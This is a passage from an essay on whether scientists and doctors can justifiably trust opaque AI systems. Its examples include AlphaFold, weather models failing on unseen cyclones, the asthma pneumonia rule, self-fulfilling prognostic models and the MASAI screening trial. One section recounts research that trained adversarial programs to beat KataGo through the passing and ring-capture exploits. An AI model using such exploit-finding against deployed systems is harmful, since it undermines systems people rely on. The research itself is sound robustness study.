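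This solution has two problems. First, nobody can read a principle of folding out of AlphaFold's weights, as they could read the library book, so nobody can criticise it or combine it with another theory. Second, Zakharova assumes that the network contains such a principle, while acknowledging that it may use shortcuts that have little to do with how proteins fold. Mizrahi, in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, quotes biologists who compare AlphaFold's method to skipping to the last scene of a film. The network learned from finished structures and predicts only those, so its success doesn't show that it represents the process of folding.

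The trilemma also depends on AlphaFold's opacity being permanent. A principle that researchers could eventually extract from the network would be unknown today but not strongly opaque. For now, weakening the requirement for a theory seems the least problematic option, because it doesn't commit anyone to a hidden principle that may not exist. But it requires an account of when a track record is good enough.

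### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Durán and Formanek proposed such an account for computer simulations and called it *computational reliabilism*. It builds on a philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that usually produces true beliefs. People were justified in believing their eyes long before anyone knew how the retina worked. Similarly, a scientist can be justified in believing a reliable simulation's result without being able to follow its steps.

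One objection is that scientists must also know that the process is reliable. Suppose two laboratories have networks that score 95% on the same test, but only one network will stay that accurate on new proteins. If actual reliability is all that matters, only that network's laboratory has justified beliefs, but neither laboratory can tell whether its own network is the reliable one. Actual reliability may be acceptable as a definition of justification, but scientists can't use it to decide what to publish.

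Durán and Formanek therefore list signs that a process is reliable. Scientists can check that the program solves its equations correctly, compare its results with measurements, see whether the results hold when the assumptions change, and ask experts to judge them. Zakharova doubts that these signs carry over to AlphaFold, because experts have no theory of folding to judge a new structure against. But CASP tested AlphaFold on structures that were new to it, and DeepMind found that it remained accurate on shapes unlike those in its training data. The main difficulty is extending this record to proteins that laboratories have been unable to measure.

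*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes a case from cosmology in which such an extension failed. Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained a network on galaxies from about 2,000 simulated universes. It could estimate how much matter was in a whole simulated universe, to within about 10%, from the properties of a single galaxy. But a network trained on one family of simulations could not do this for galaxies from another family, and because it was opaque, it was hard to find out why.

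The paper still defends using opaque methods. It says developers should train a system on a wide range of physically reasonable cases, track the biases their choices introduce, and test the system in an area scientists have already explored by other means. In unexplored areas, scientists would need additional evidence. Under these conditions, an opaque system can justify a belief without any explanation of how the system works, but only within independently established limits.

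### Trusting a network, an instrument or an expert

Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that scientists cannot trust a network for the same reasons they trust instruments and colleagues. Scientists rely on both every day without having checked how the instruments work or how their colleagues reasoned.

Some instruments are reliable because a physical process connects them to what they measure. Radiation entering a Geiger counter knocks electrons loose from a gas and triggers an electrical pulse. Users don't have to understand the process. Seventeenth-century astronomers had no adequate theory of lenses, but light still passed from the object through the telescope to the eye. A neural network runs on a physical computer, but its prediction about a new protein comes from a learned mathematical function, not from a physical process that starts in that protein.

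Other instruments, such as computer simulations, are reliable because they carry out procedures that people understand. Someone who simulates a double pendulum knows the equations and why the method for solving them works, even if the calculation is too long to check by hand. People know how to do a trained network's arithmetic, but not what principle it applies or when that principle stops holding.

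Trust in experts depends on reasons that somebody can examine. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician says it is true, but this is sound only if the mathematician, or someone the mathematician relies on, has a proof. With AlphaFold, nobody can give the reasons for a particular predicted structure. Methods that estimate which inputs influenced an output don't supply those reasons, because they show how the output would change if the input changed slightly, not why anyone should believe it.

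Duede also denies that past accuracy alone is enough. Networks that do equally well on a test can behave differently in use, and rare cases may be too varied for any test set to cover. He still thinks scientists can be justified in trusting such networks, but only through a new kind of justification that philosophers have yet to work out.

The contrast with the telescope is probably less sharp than Duede suggests. Astronomers could build a kind of track record for a telescope by pointing it at a distant tower and then walking over to check what they had seen. Understanding the physical process gave them a reason to extend that record to the Moon, since glass bends light from the Moon and from a tower in the same way. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that a network processes an unfamiliar protein in the same way as the ones in the test.

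Mizrahi proposes a stricter rule, that scientists use opaque systems for discovery but not for justification. He argues that other researchers must be able to examine scientific methods, and that where an idea came from is not evidence that it is true. Scientists should therefore test an idea from an opaque system just as they would test one from a dream. The rule allows the work on knots and on halicin, but forbids citing an untested AlphaFold structure as support for a claim.

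The comparison with dreams leaves out AlphaFold's track record. If Kekulé had dreamed the structures of a hundred molecules and a blind test had shown ninety to be right, chemists would have had good reason to take his next dream seriously. Mizrahi allows that an idea's origin can matter if that origin is part of an established method of justification, and blind tests are one way to establish a method. His demand for openness is the stronger argument, but it works only if scientists must be able to follow a process to be justified in trusting it, which computational reliabilists deny.

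The CDK20 project shows how discovery and justification can become hard to separate. While the chemists used the predicted structure only to choose molecules, their justification came from laboratory tests. If they then cited the same structure to explain why the successful molecule attached to the protein, the prediction would become part of their evidence. AlphaFold's record provides good support for claims about the protein's overall shape where confidence is high. It provides much less support for claims about how the molecule attaches, because that depends on the exact positions of side chains, and AlphaFold 2 does not take attached molecules into account. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, does predict how molecules attach to proteins, though it also fails in some cases.

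## Why do systems with good records fail?

A system can pass a fair test and still fail often in use, simply because the mix of cases changes. Suppose a program misreads 1% of the scans in a test. Half of its errors come from patients with a metal implant, who make up 0.5% of the test and whose scans the program always gets wrong. The other half fall among the remaining 99.5% of scans, where the error rate is about 0.5%. If a clinic then uses the program, and 20% of its patients have implants, the error rate there will be

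0.20 × 100% + 0.80 × 0.5% ≈ 20.4%.

The program is no worse than before on either kind of patient. The 3/n bound holds only while the mix of patients stays the same, so it does not cover this case. A small test may miss the weakness, since 200 random scans have about a 37% chance of including no implants.

If the testers had counted errors separately for patients with implants, the clinic could have worked out the 20.4% in advance without knowing how the program reads a scan. But someone has to think of implants first. Testers can divide a set of scans by age, scanner, hospital and much else, and the program may be weak on a group that nobody has thought to test separately.

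Two systems can also get the same test score by following different rules. Suppose a hospital scans its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, which leaves a recognisable mark on the image. A network trained there to detect pneumonia might learn to look for cloudy patches in the lungs or for the mark. Either rule could be right 95% of the time at that hospital. At a hospital that uses the portable machine for everyone, a network that relied on the mark would diagnose pneumonia in every patient.

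D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem *underspecification* in their 2020 paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many systems that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. The training data don't determine which rule a network learns, so the choice may depend on something as arbitrary as the network's random starting weights. More scans from the same hospital would not reveal which rule a network had learned. Researchers would have to look inside the network or test it somewhere else, and in the best-documented failures they found the problem by testing.

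### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the program whose analysis largely supported AlphaGo's move 37, plays far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker started from random weights and played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to that network's weights.

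A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead, and training the attacker took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

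They trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found a much more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

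The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues judged much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Yet human amateurs beat the attacker easily. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attacker's strategy from its games and won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the program nine free stones, an advantage that would normally make a professional unbeatable.

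Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019 without, as far as the researchers knew, exploiting this weakness. Years of expert use were a poor test because strong players rarely try such bad strategies. KataGo's developer later suggested that the network had learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups. Anyone who had known this in 2019 could have predicted the problem, but nobody knew it, and the researchers looked inside the network only after the attack had worked. They found a few sets of values in its 26th layer that changed sharply when a single stone broke the ring, which showed where to look for the fault but didn't explain it.

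The developer responded by starting a small share of KataGo's training games from ring positions. That stopped the original attacker, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers that won again (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). They also tried two repairs. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other was a new Go program built around a transformer, in case the fault lay in KataGo's type of network, which processes the board through small local patches.

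| Repaired program | New attack | Positions the program examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Offering a trade of stones that KataGo misjudged | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with further training positions | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
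| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker, for example, won only 4% of games when the nine-round version of KataGo examined 4,096 positions. But each repair taught the network to handle only the attacks it had trained on, and small changes to the ring defeated it again. The variations look almost the same to a human player and are equally easy to answer. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the weakness probably comes from training by self-play, or from neural networks more generally.

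The rule about passing held up better. When the researchers trained the next attacker against it, none of that attacker's wins came from the passing trick. They had understood exactly what was going wrong and could state the fix in terms of the rules of Go, so it covered every game. Nobody has been able to write such a rule for rings, because nobody knows precisely how KataGo misjudges them.

### Storms and heat records outside the training data

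AI has a more encouraging record in weather forecasting. Conventional weather models solve physical equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. AI models learn from decades of past weather, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of the past atmosphere that combines observations with a physical model. Once trained, they run at least 10,000 times faster than conventional models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physical model is a standard benchmark, put an AI ensemble into operation in 2025. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same period, and its spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

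AI models are now very good at forecasting tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons). *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that its developers tested on storms from 2023 to 2025. On average, its forecasts of each storm's path, strength and size were as accurate as those leading operational models issued at least a day later. The developers compare this gain to a decade of ordinary progress.

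A system can be accurate on average and still fail in rare cases. Pangu-Weather, an earlier AI model, also predicted cyclone paths better than physical models overall. But *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that it did poorly on the few storms that turned abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created a distribution shift on purpose. A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the historical record contains no example. They trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015 after removing every sample with a strong tropical cyclone, roughly Category 3 and above on the five-point hurricane scale. Because this removed a quarter of the data, they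 also trained a comparison version that kept the strong storms but lost a random quarter of the samples. They trained each version five times from different random weights and tested them all on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The comparison version forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones failed. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, and in these storms it fell below 970 hectopascals. The lowest tropical pressure in the reduced training data was 988, and the model's forecasts barely went below 980. When the researchers started it from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Forecasters relying on it would have prepared for a moderate hurricane, with no sign that the forecast was unreliable.

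Standard scores didn't reveal this, because both versions were about equally accurate on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strong ones. Checking the forecasts against physics wouldn't have identified the bad model either. Around a real cyclone, the inward force from the difference in pressure nearly balances the outward effects of the wind's circular motion and the Earth's rotation. Sun and colleagues found that forecasts from the model trained on all the data also broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, although they predicted the storms' strength reasonably well.

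Knowledge of storms was a better guide to where the model would fail. The reduced training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones, probably because they draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour. When the researchers removed strong tropical cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could learn from those in other basins and did much better. A meteorologist could have guessed this pattern from the physics without examining the inside of the network, though the researchers were surprised that it held, because the model also receives information about which region it is forecasting.

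#### Who forecasts records better

Evidence from real record-breaking weather at first seemed to favour physical models. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of record heat, cold and wind around the world. The AI models underestimated both how often records would be broken and by how much, especially for heat.

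*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison was unfair. Developers trained most of the AI models in such studies to give a single forecast that minimises squared error. The best forecast under that measure is the average of the possible outcomes. If a day is equally likely to reach 34°C or 40°C, the model should forecast 37°C. That forecast can't break a record of 38°C, even though the day has an even chance of doing so. A single run of a physical model, by contrast, shows one possible outcome, so it may show 40°C.

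To avoid this problem, Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts for 2022 from two AI models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, and from ECMWF's physical model. They defined a record as any temperature above the highest in ERA5 for the same place, month and hour between 1979 and 2017. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 11–21% for GenCast and 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A routine statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's share to 9–16%, but the AI models still had better Brier scores for records. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than the uncorrected physical ensemble's.

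This is good evidence that AI ensembles can forecast record heat, but it doesn't contradict the experiment with missing cyclones. A temperature that would be a record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model trained on data from the whole world probably had similar weather in its training data. The removed cyclones were stronger than anything from the tropics that remained in the training data. The comparison also covers only one year and one kind of extreme.

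Cyclone winds remain a weakness in some of the same models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. In 2025, WeatherNext 2 predicted the storm's location better than ECMWF's physical ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. But WeatherNext 2 and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. ERA5, the models' original training data, also understates cyclone winds, and the models' winds remained close to ERA5's even after further training on more accurate data. Chalumeau and colleagues note that this resemblance doesn't prove the models inherited the error. Still, anyone who knew about this flaw in ERA5 had reason to expect the models' winds to be too weak.

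In the dispute over records and in the case of weak winds, people needed to know what the network's developers had trained it to produce and what was wrong with the training data, but they didn't need to understand the network's internal steps. Developers can explain a system's training goal and the flaws in its data even when the system is completely opaque.

### Predictors that do not follow the physics

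Drug designers would like to know whether AlphaFold 3's predictions of how a molecule attaches to a protein depend on which atoms attract or repel each other. In 2025, Matthew Masters and colleagues at the University of Basel tested this on CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells. They replaced the amino acids lining the binding site with glycine, which has almost no side chain, removing most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs still placed ATP in the site.

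That result alone isn't conclusive, because ATP also bonds with the protein's backbone, which this change leaves intact. In another version, the group filled the site with the bulky side chains of phenylalanine. The programs still tended to place ATP there, sometimes with atoms overlapping, which is physically impossible. The group did not make the altered proteins, but no experiment is needed to rule out overlapping atoms.

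The likely explanation is that the programs were trained on many structures of CDK2 and its relatives with a molecule in that site. Laboratories mostly publish structures in which a molecule did attach, so the training data contain few examples of molecules failing to attach. A chemist who knew this could have predicted the problem, but demonstrating it took a test with altered proteins. The problem matters because bacteria and tumours often become resistant to a drug through a mutation in the binding site, and a chemist can't detect that resistance with a program that still places the drug there.

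The same question is easier to study in a simulated world whose laws the researchers set. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used such a world to train the transformer that learned orbits but no consistent law of gravity. The training data were 10 million sequences of planetary positions generated from Newton's laws, each for a different solar system. The transformer's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems that were new to it.

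Newton's law makes the gravitational force on a planet proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further on forces, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

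The comparison may have put the transformer at a disadvantage. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, just as heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. The mass would show up mainly as a slight wobble of the Sun, but Vafa and colleagues rounded positions to steps of about 1.4% of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and Jupiter moves the Sun by only about a third of that. The transformer may therefore have had little way of inferring a planet's mass, which Newton's formula requires. This probably doesn't fully explain its poor force predictions, because they were also poor for our own solar system, where the researchers had given it 1% of the correct forces. A network using Newton's law could have worked out each planet's mass from those.

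A second experiment, with the board game Othello, suggests why a network may predict well without learning the underlying law. The researchers trained networks on lists of moves to predict the next legal one, then trained one of them further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, yet the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept the information it needed to predict legal moves but lost some that other tasks would require. Similarly, predicting a planet's next position may require only a good description of its path, such as Kepler's ellipses.

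The transformer predicted orbits accurately but failed to generalise to forces, so its record on orbits gave no reason to trust it with the new task. Vafa and colleagues discovered this by testing the network on new tasks. They chose that method partly because large networks are hard to inspect, and partly because what researchers find inside a network may not show how it will behave on new data.

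### How far broader tests can repair a record

Human theories also fail outside the range in which people have tested them. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* that Euclid, Ptolemy and Ibn al-Haytham described how light behaves quite accurately while being wrong about how vision works. Newton's mechanics fails for bodies moving close to the speed of light, and physicists could not have learned that from the theory itself. Even a model built on well-established physics can predict poorly where it matters, as ECMWF's uncorrected ensemble did with record heat. It would therefore be unfair to reject opaque systems merely because they fail on unfamiliar cases.

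A theory, however, has assumptions that people can check separately. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume and temperature, assumes that the molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. A chemist who knows this can predict, without testing a given gas, that the law will fail when the gas is dense and close to turning into a liquid. Nobody can list such assumptions for KataGo, so testers have to search for failures, and their search is limited by their guesses about where to look or by the program they build to do the searching.

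Such searches can work well when the conditions of use stay fairly stable. Once developers know that a weather model makes cyclones too weak, they can add better data and test it on later storms. Developers trained the operational cyclone model on a database of past cyclones as well as global weather data, and it outperformed leading operational models on both strength and location. Unlike storms, an opponent in Go or a person trying to deceive a fraud detector can change their behaviour to exploit a system's mistakes. This is why repairs that stopped every known attack on KataGo kept failing against new ones.

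Testing on events that have never happened is harder because nobody has measured the right answer. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) offer a way to simulate such events. They made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until the storm turned west towards the American coast in a weather model, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Developers could give an AI model the same starting conditions and see whether it also predicts the turn, but if it didn't, no observation could settle which forecast was right. They would have to rely on a physical model, and therefore on people's understanding of the atmosphere.

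## Does accurate prediction justify acting on a system's decisions?

Acting on a prediction can change the outcome. For example, doctors may treat a patient differently if a system predicts that the patient will die. A test on past cases measures how well a system predicts outcomes under existing practice, so the results may no longer apply once people act on its predictions and practice changes. The best evidence for acting on a system is usually a trial that compares outcomes with and without it. Such a trial can work even if nobody understands the system, but it isn't possible for some decisions.

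To decide whether to treat a patient, a doctor needs to know the chance of a good result with the treatment and the chance without it. Most predictive models instead estimate how often a result occurred among similar past patients, who received whatever treatment their doctors chose. Each patient either got the treatment or didn't, so the records never show what would have happened otherwise.

### The asthma rule

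*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that ran into this problem. Its researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

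Another method in the project produced rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger for these patients, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana adds in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble sooner and get to a doctor faster.

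Held-out data would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in it had also received intensive care. A model could correctly predict that they would survive, but a hospital that sent asthma patients home because of that prediction would take away the care that kept them alive.

The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma rule from the same kind of records, though nobody saw it inside them. They knew several ways to remove the rule, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive care, a network might have learned to send them home. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, which gives each fact about a patient a weight and adds up the weights. It had also learned the asthma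 rule, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project. It learned the asthma rule again and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

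The philosopher Alex London argues that the model in this case correctly identified who was likely to die under standard care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a question the records couldn't answer. With full information about each patient's treatment, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. London is right that opacity didn't cause the error, since the readable models made it too. But doctors found the error by reading the rule, and recognised it because they already knew about asthma. They might easily have accepted an equally dangerous rule about something less familiar.

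### Predictions that make themselves come true

Suppose a program predicts that 100 patients will die, and a hospital withholds treatment because it seems pointless. All 100 die, and when the hospital checks the predictions, it finds that they were 100% accurate. But treating everyone would have saved 40 of these patients and lowered the program's measured accuracy to 60%.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. The prediction changed the outcome for the 40 patients whom treatment would have saved. The other 60 would have died even with treatment, so the prediction only meant that they died untreated. The hospital's records look the same for both groups, so nobody can tell from them that the treatment works.

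A program that keeps learning from such records could become more confident in the same mistake. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor predicted outcome. This would help, but doctors may have treated those patients because they saw a sign of hope that isn't in the records. Their survival would then make the treatment look better than it is.

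*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives an example about ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is expensive and risky, so a hospital might not offer it to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. If a model puts stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure below that line, they stop receiving ECMO and their survival may get worse. ECMO might meanwhile improve enough to help them, but the hospital would have no new cases from which to find out.

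van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this can happen without the usual measures of accuracy getting worse. In their main example, a medical centre has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

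To see the effect on the model's score, suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the slow-growing group.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours: alive after six months | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumours: alive after six months | 40 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.65 | 0.73 |

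A model's AUC can rise when its use harms patients. If fifteen more patients die within six months, all in the group that already had the worse outlook, the AUC goes up because the model now separates survivors from non-survivors more cleanly. Conversely, if doctors give an effective drug to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, many of those heart attacks won't occur, and the model will seem less accurate. A hospital that watched only the AUC might keep the harmful model and drop the useful one.

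Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and how often events happen, has a similar problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, the model has not helped patients. In the two-group case, if the model gave the fast-growing group a 40% chance of survival and was calibrated at both times, 40% of that group survived before and 40% afterwards. The other group's survival rate also stayed the same. So either doctors treated each group as they had before, or their changes to treatment did not affect survival.

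The proofs cover a deliberately simple setting in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the new rule uses a fixed threshold. The group used simulated data rather than hospital records, so the work doesn't show how many models in use are harmful. But under ordinary treatment effects, the simulations produced harmful models whose AUC rose, in some cases by more than 0.1. Some real scores do guide decisions in the risky direction. For example, doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

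The group recommends randomly choosing which doctors get access to the model and comparing how their patients fare. This directly tests whether giving doctors the model helps their patients, and it works the same way for a neural network as for a readable rule. Hospitals could instead compare patients' outcomes before and after they introduce a model, but other things may have changed in the meantime.

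### When a trial can replace an explanation

London uses the history of medicine to defend relying on systems that nobody can explain. In a passage quoted in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025), he notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for decades and still aren't certain how it works. London argues that if trials show a treatment helps, patients shouldn't have to wait for the explanation.

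London adds that convincing explanations have misled doctors. For many years, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they believed that taking more tissue would stop the cancer returning. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well. In another trial, researchers gave vitamin A and the related compound beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying at higher rates than those not taking them. London therefore wants regulators to approve each system for specific tasks, after prospective trials that measure results patients care about.

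Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, put the case more bluntly in a February 2020 tweet, which *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* reproduces. He asked people to imagine having cancer and choosing between an AI surgeon that can't explain how it works but cures 90% of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

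If those figures come from a fair randomised trial, banning the AI surgeon would mean about ten fewer cures for every hundred patients, which is a lot to give up for an explanation. Without such a trial, the AI surgeon might have cured 90% of its patients because most of them had small tumours, and it could still be worse than the human surgeon.

The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied to Hinton by asking who was in the 10% that the AI failed to cure. Suppose 80% of patients belong to a group in which the AI surgeon cures 97.5%, and 20% belong to a group in which it cures 60%. The average is

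0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%.

If the human surgeon cures 80% of both groups, patients in the smaller group should choose the human. A large enough trial can show this by counting each group's results separately. But the difference doesn't justify banning the AI surgeon, because the larger group would lose a great deal.

An explanation also has uses that a cure rate can't replace. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* objects that medicine also involves relations between people, and that an opaque system leaves patients without answers to important questions about their treatment. The comparison with lithium leaves out part of this loss, because a psychiatrist who may not know how lithium works can still say why she chose it for this patient. If an opaque system made the choice, she may only be able to say that patients did better in a trial when doctors followed the system's advice.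 Many patients would accept that answer when the benefit is large, but they should know it is the only one available.

Even an accurate system may fail to improve decisions, because people have to use it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to the language model GPT-4. The model scored 92% on its own. Doctors scored 76% with access to it and 74% without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

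#### What the MASAI trial found

Breast screening provides much better evidence for acting on an opaque system. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or AI-supported reading. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains.

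*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final analysis. It looked mainly at *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The first line of the table comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez summarises.

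| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists also did 44% fewer readings. That alone would be valuable to a health service short of radiologists, if women were no worse off.

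The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to call AI support "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard. The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. There were 82 with AI support and 93 without, which Lund University announced as "fewer missed cancer cases", but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), by an expert panel, also describes the reduction as non-significant.

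The higher sensitivity is statistically significant, but it could partly reflect overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers so slow-growing that they would never have caused harm. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or about 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) with AI support, so finding these harmless cancers would also raise it. Overdiagnosis leads to unnecessary surgery and other treatment. The expert panel thinks the extra cancers point to a real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but as Sánchez notes, none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

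The MASAI trial tested the decision that health services have to make, which is whether to let AI scores determine how many radiologists read a mammogram. Nobody needed to know how the network arrived at a score. The results support using the software in a programme like Sweden's, with radiologists still reading every image, but not letting it read mammograms alone.

The trial also tested only one version of the software, 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and version 1.7 to 87.1%. A clinic that installs version 2.1 is therefore using a system that the trial didn't test, even if it seems to perform better. London's comparison with drugs is weaker here, because aspirin is the same molecule it was a century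 ago.

### Decisions that no trial can settle

A randomised trial needs many similar cases, results that arrive in time to be useful, and failures that people can tolerate. Brain surgery meets these conditions better than it might seem. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) stresses that a wrong decision in neurosurgery can cause permanent disability or death, and that the next error is very hard to prevent if nobody can find out why an opaque system made the last one. But surgeons operate on many patients, so researchers can still measure whether a system's advice reduces the number harmed.

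Accurate predictions are harder to rely on when people can carry out a plan only once. Suppose an opaque system recommends releasing mosquitoes with a gene designed to spread through the wild population and stop the mosquitoes from transmitting malaria. Once the gene has spread, nobody may be able to remove it, and researchers would have no second continent for comparison. The system might have correctly predicted the results of a thousand laboratory experiments, but none of them involved a whole ecosystem.

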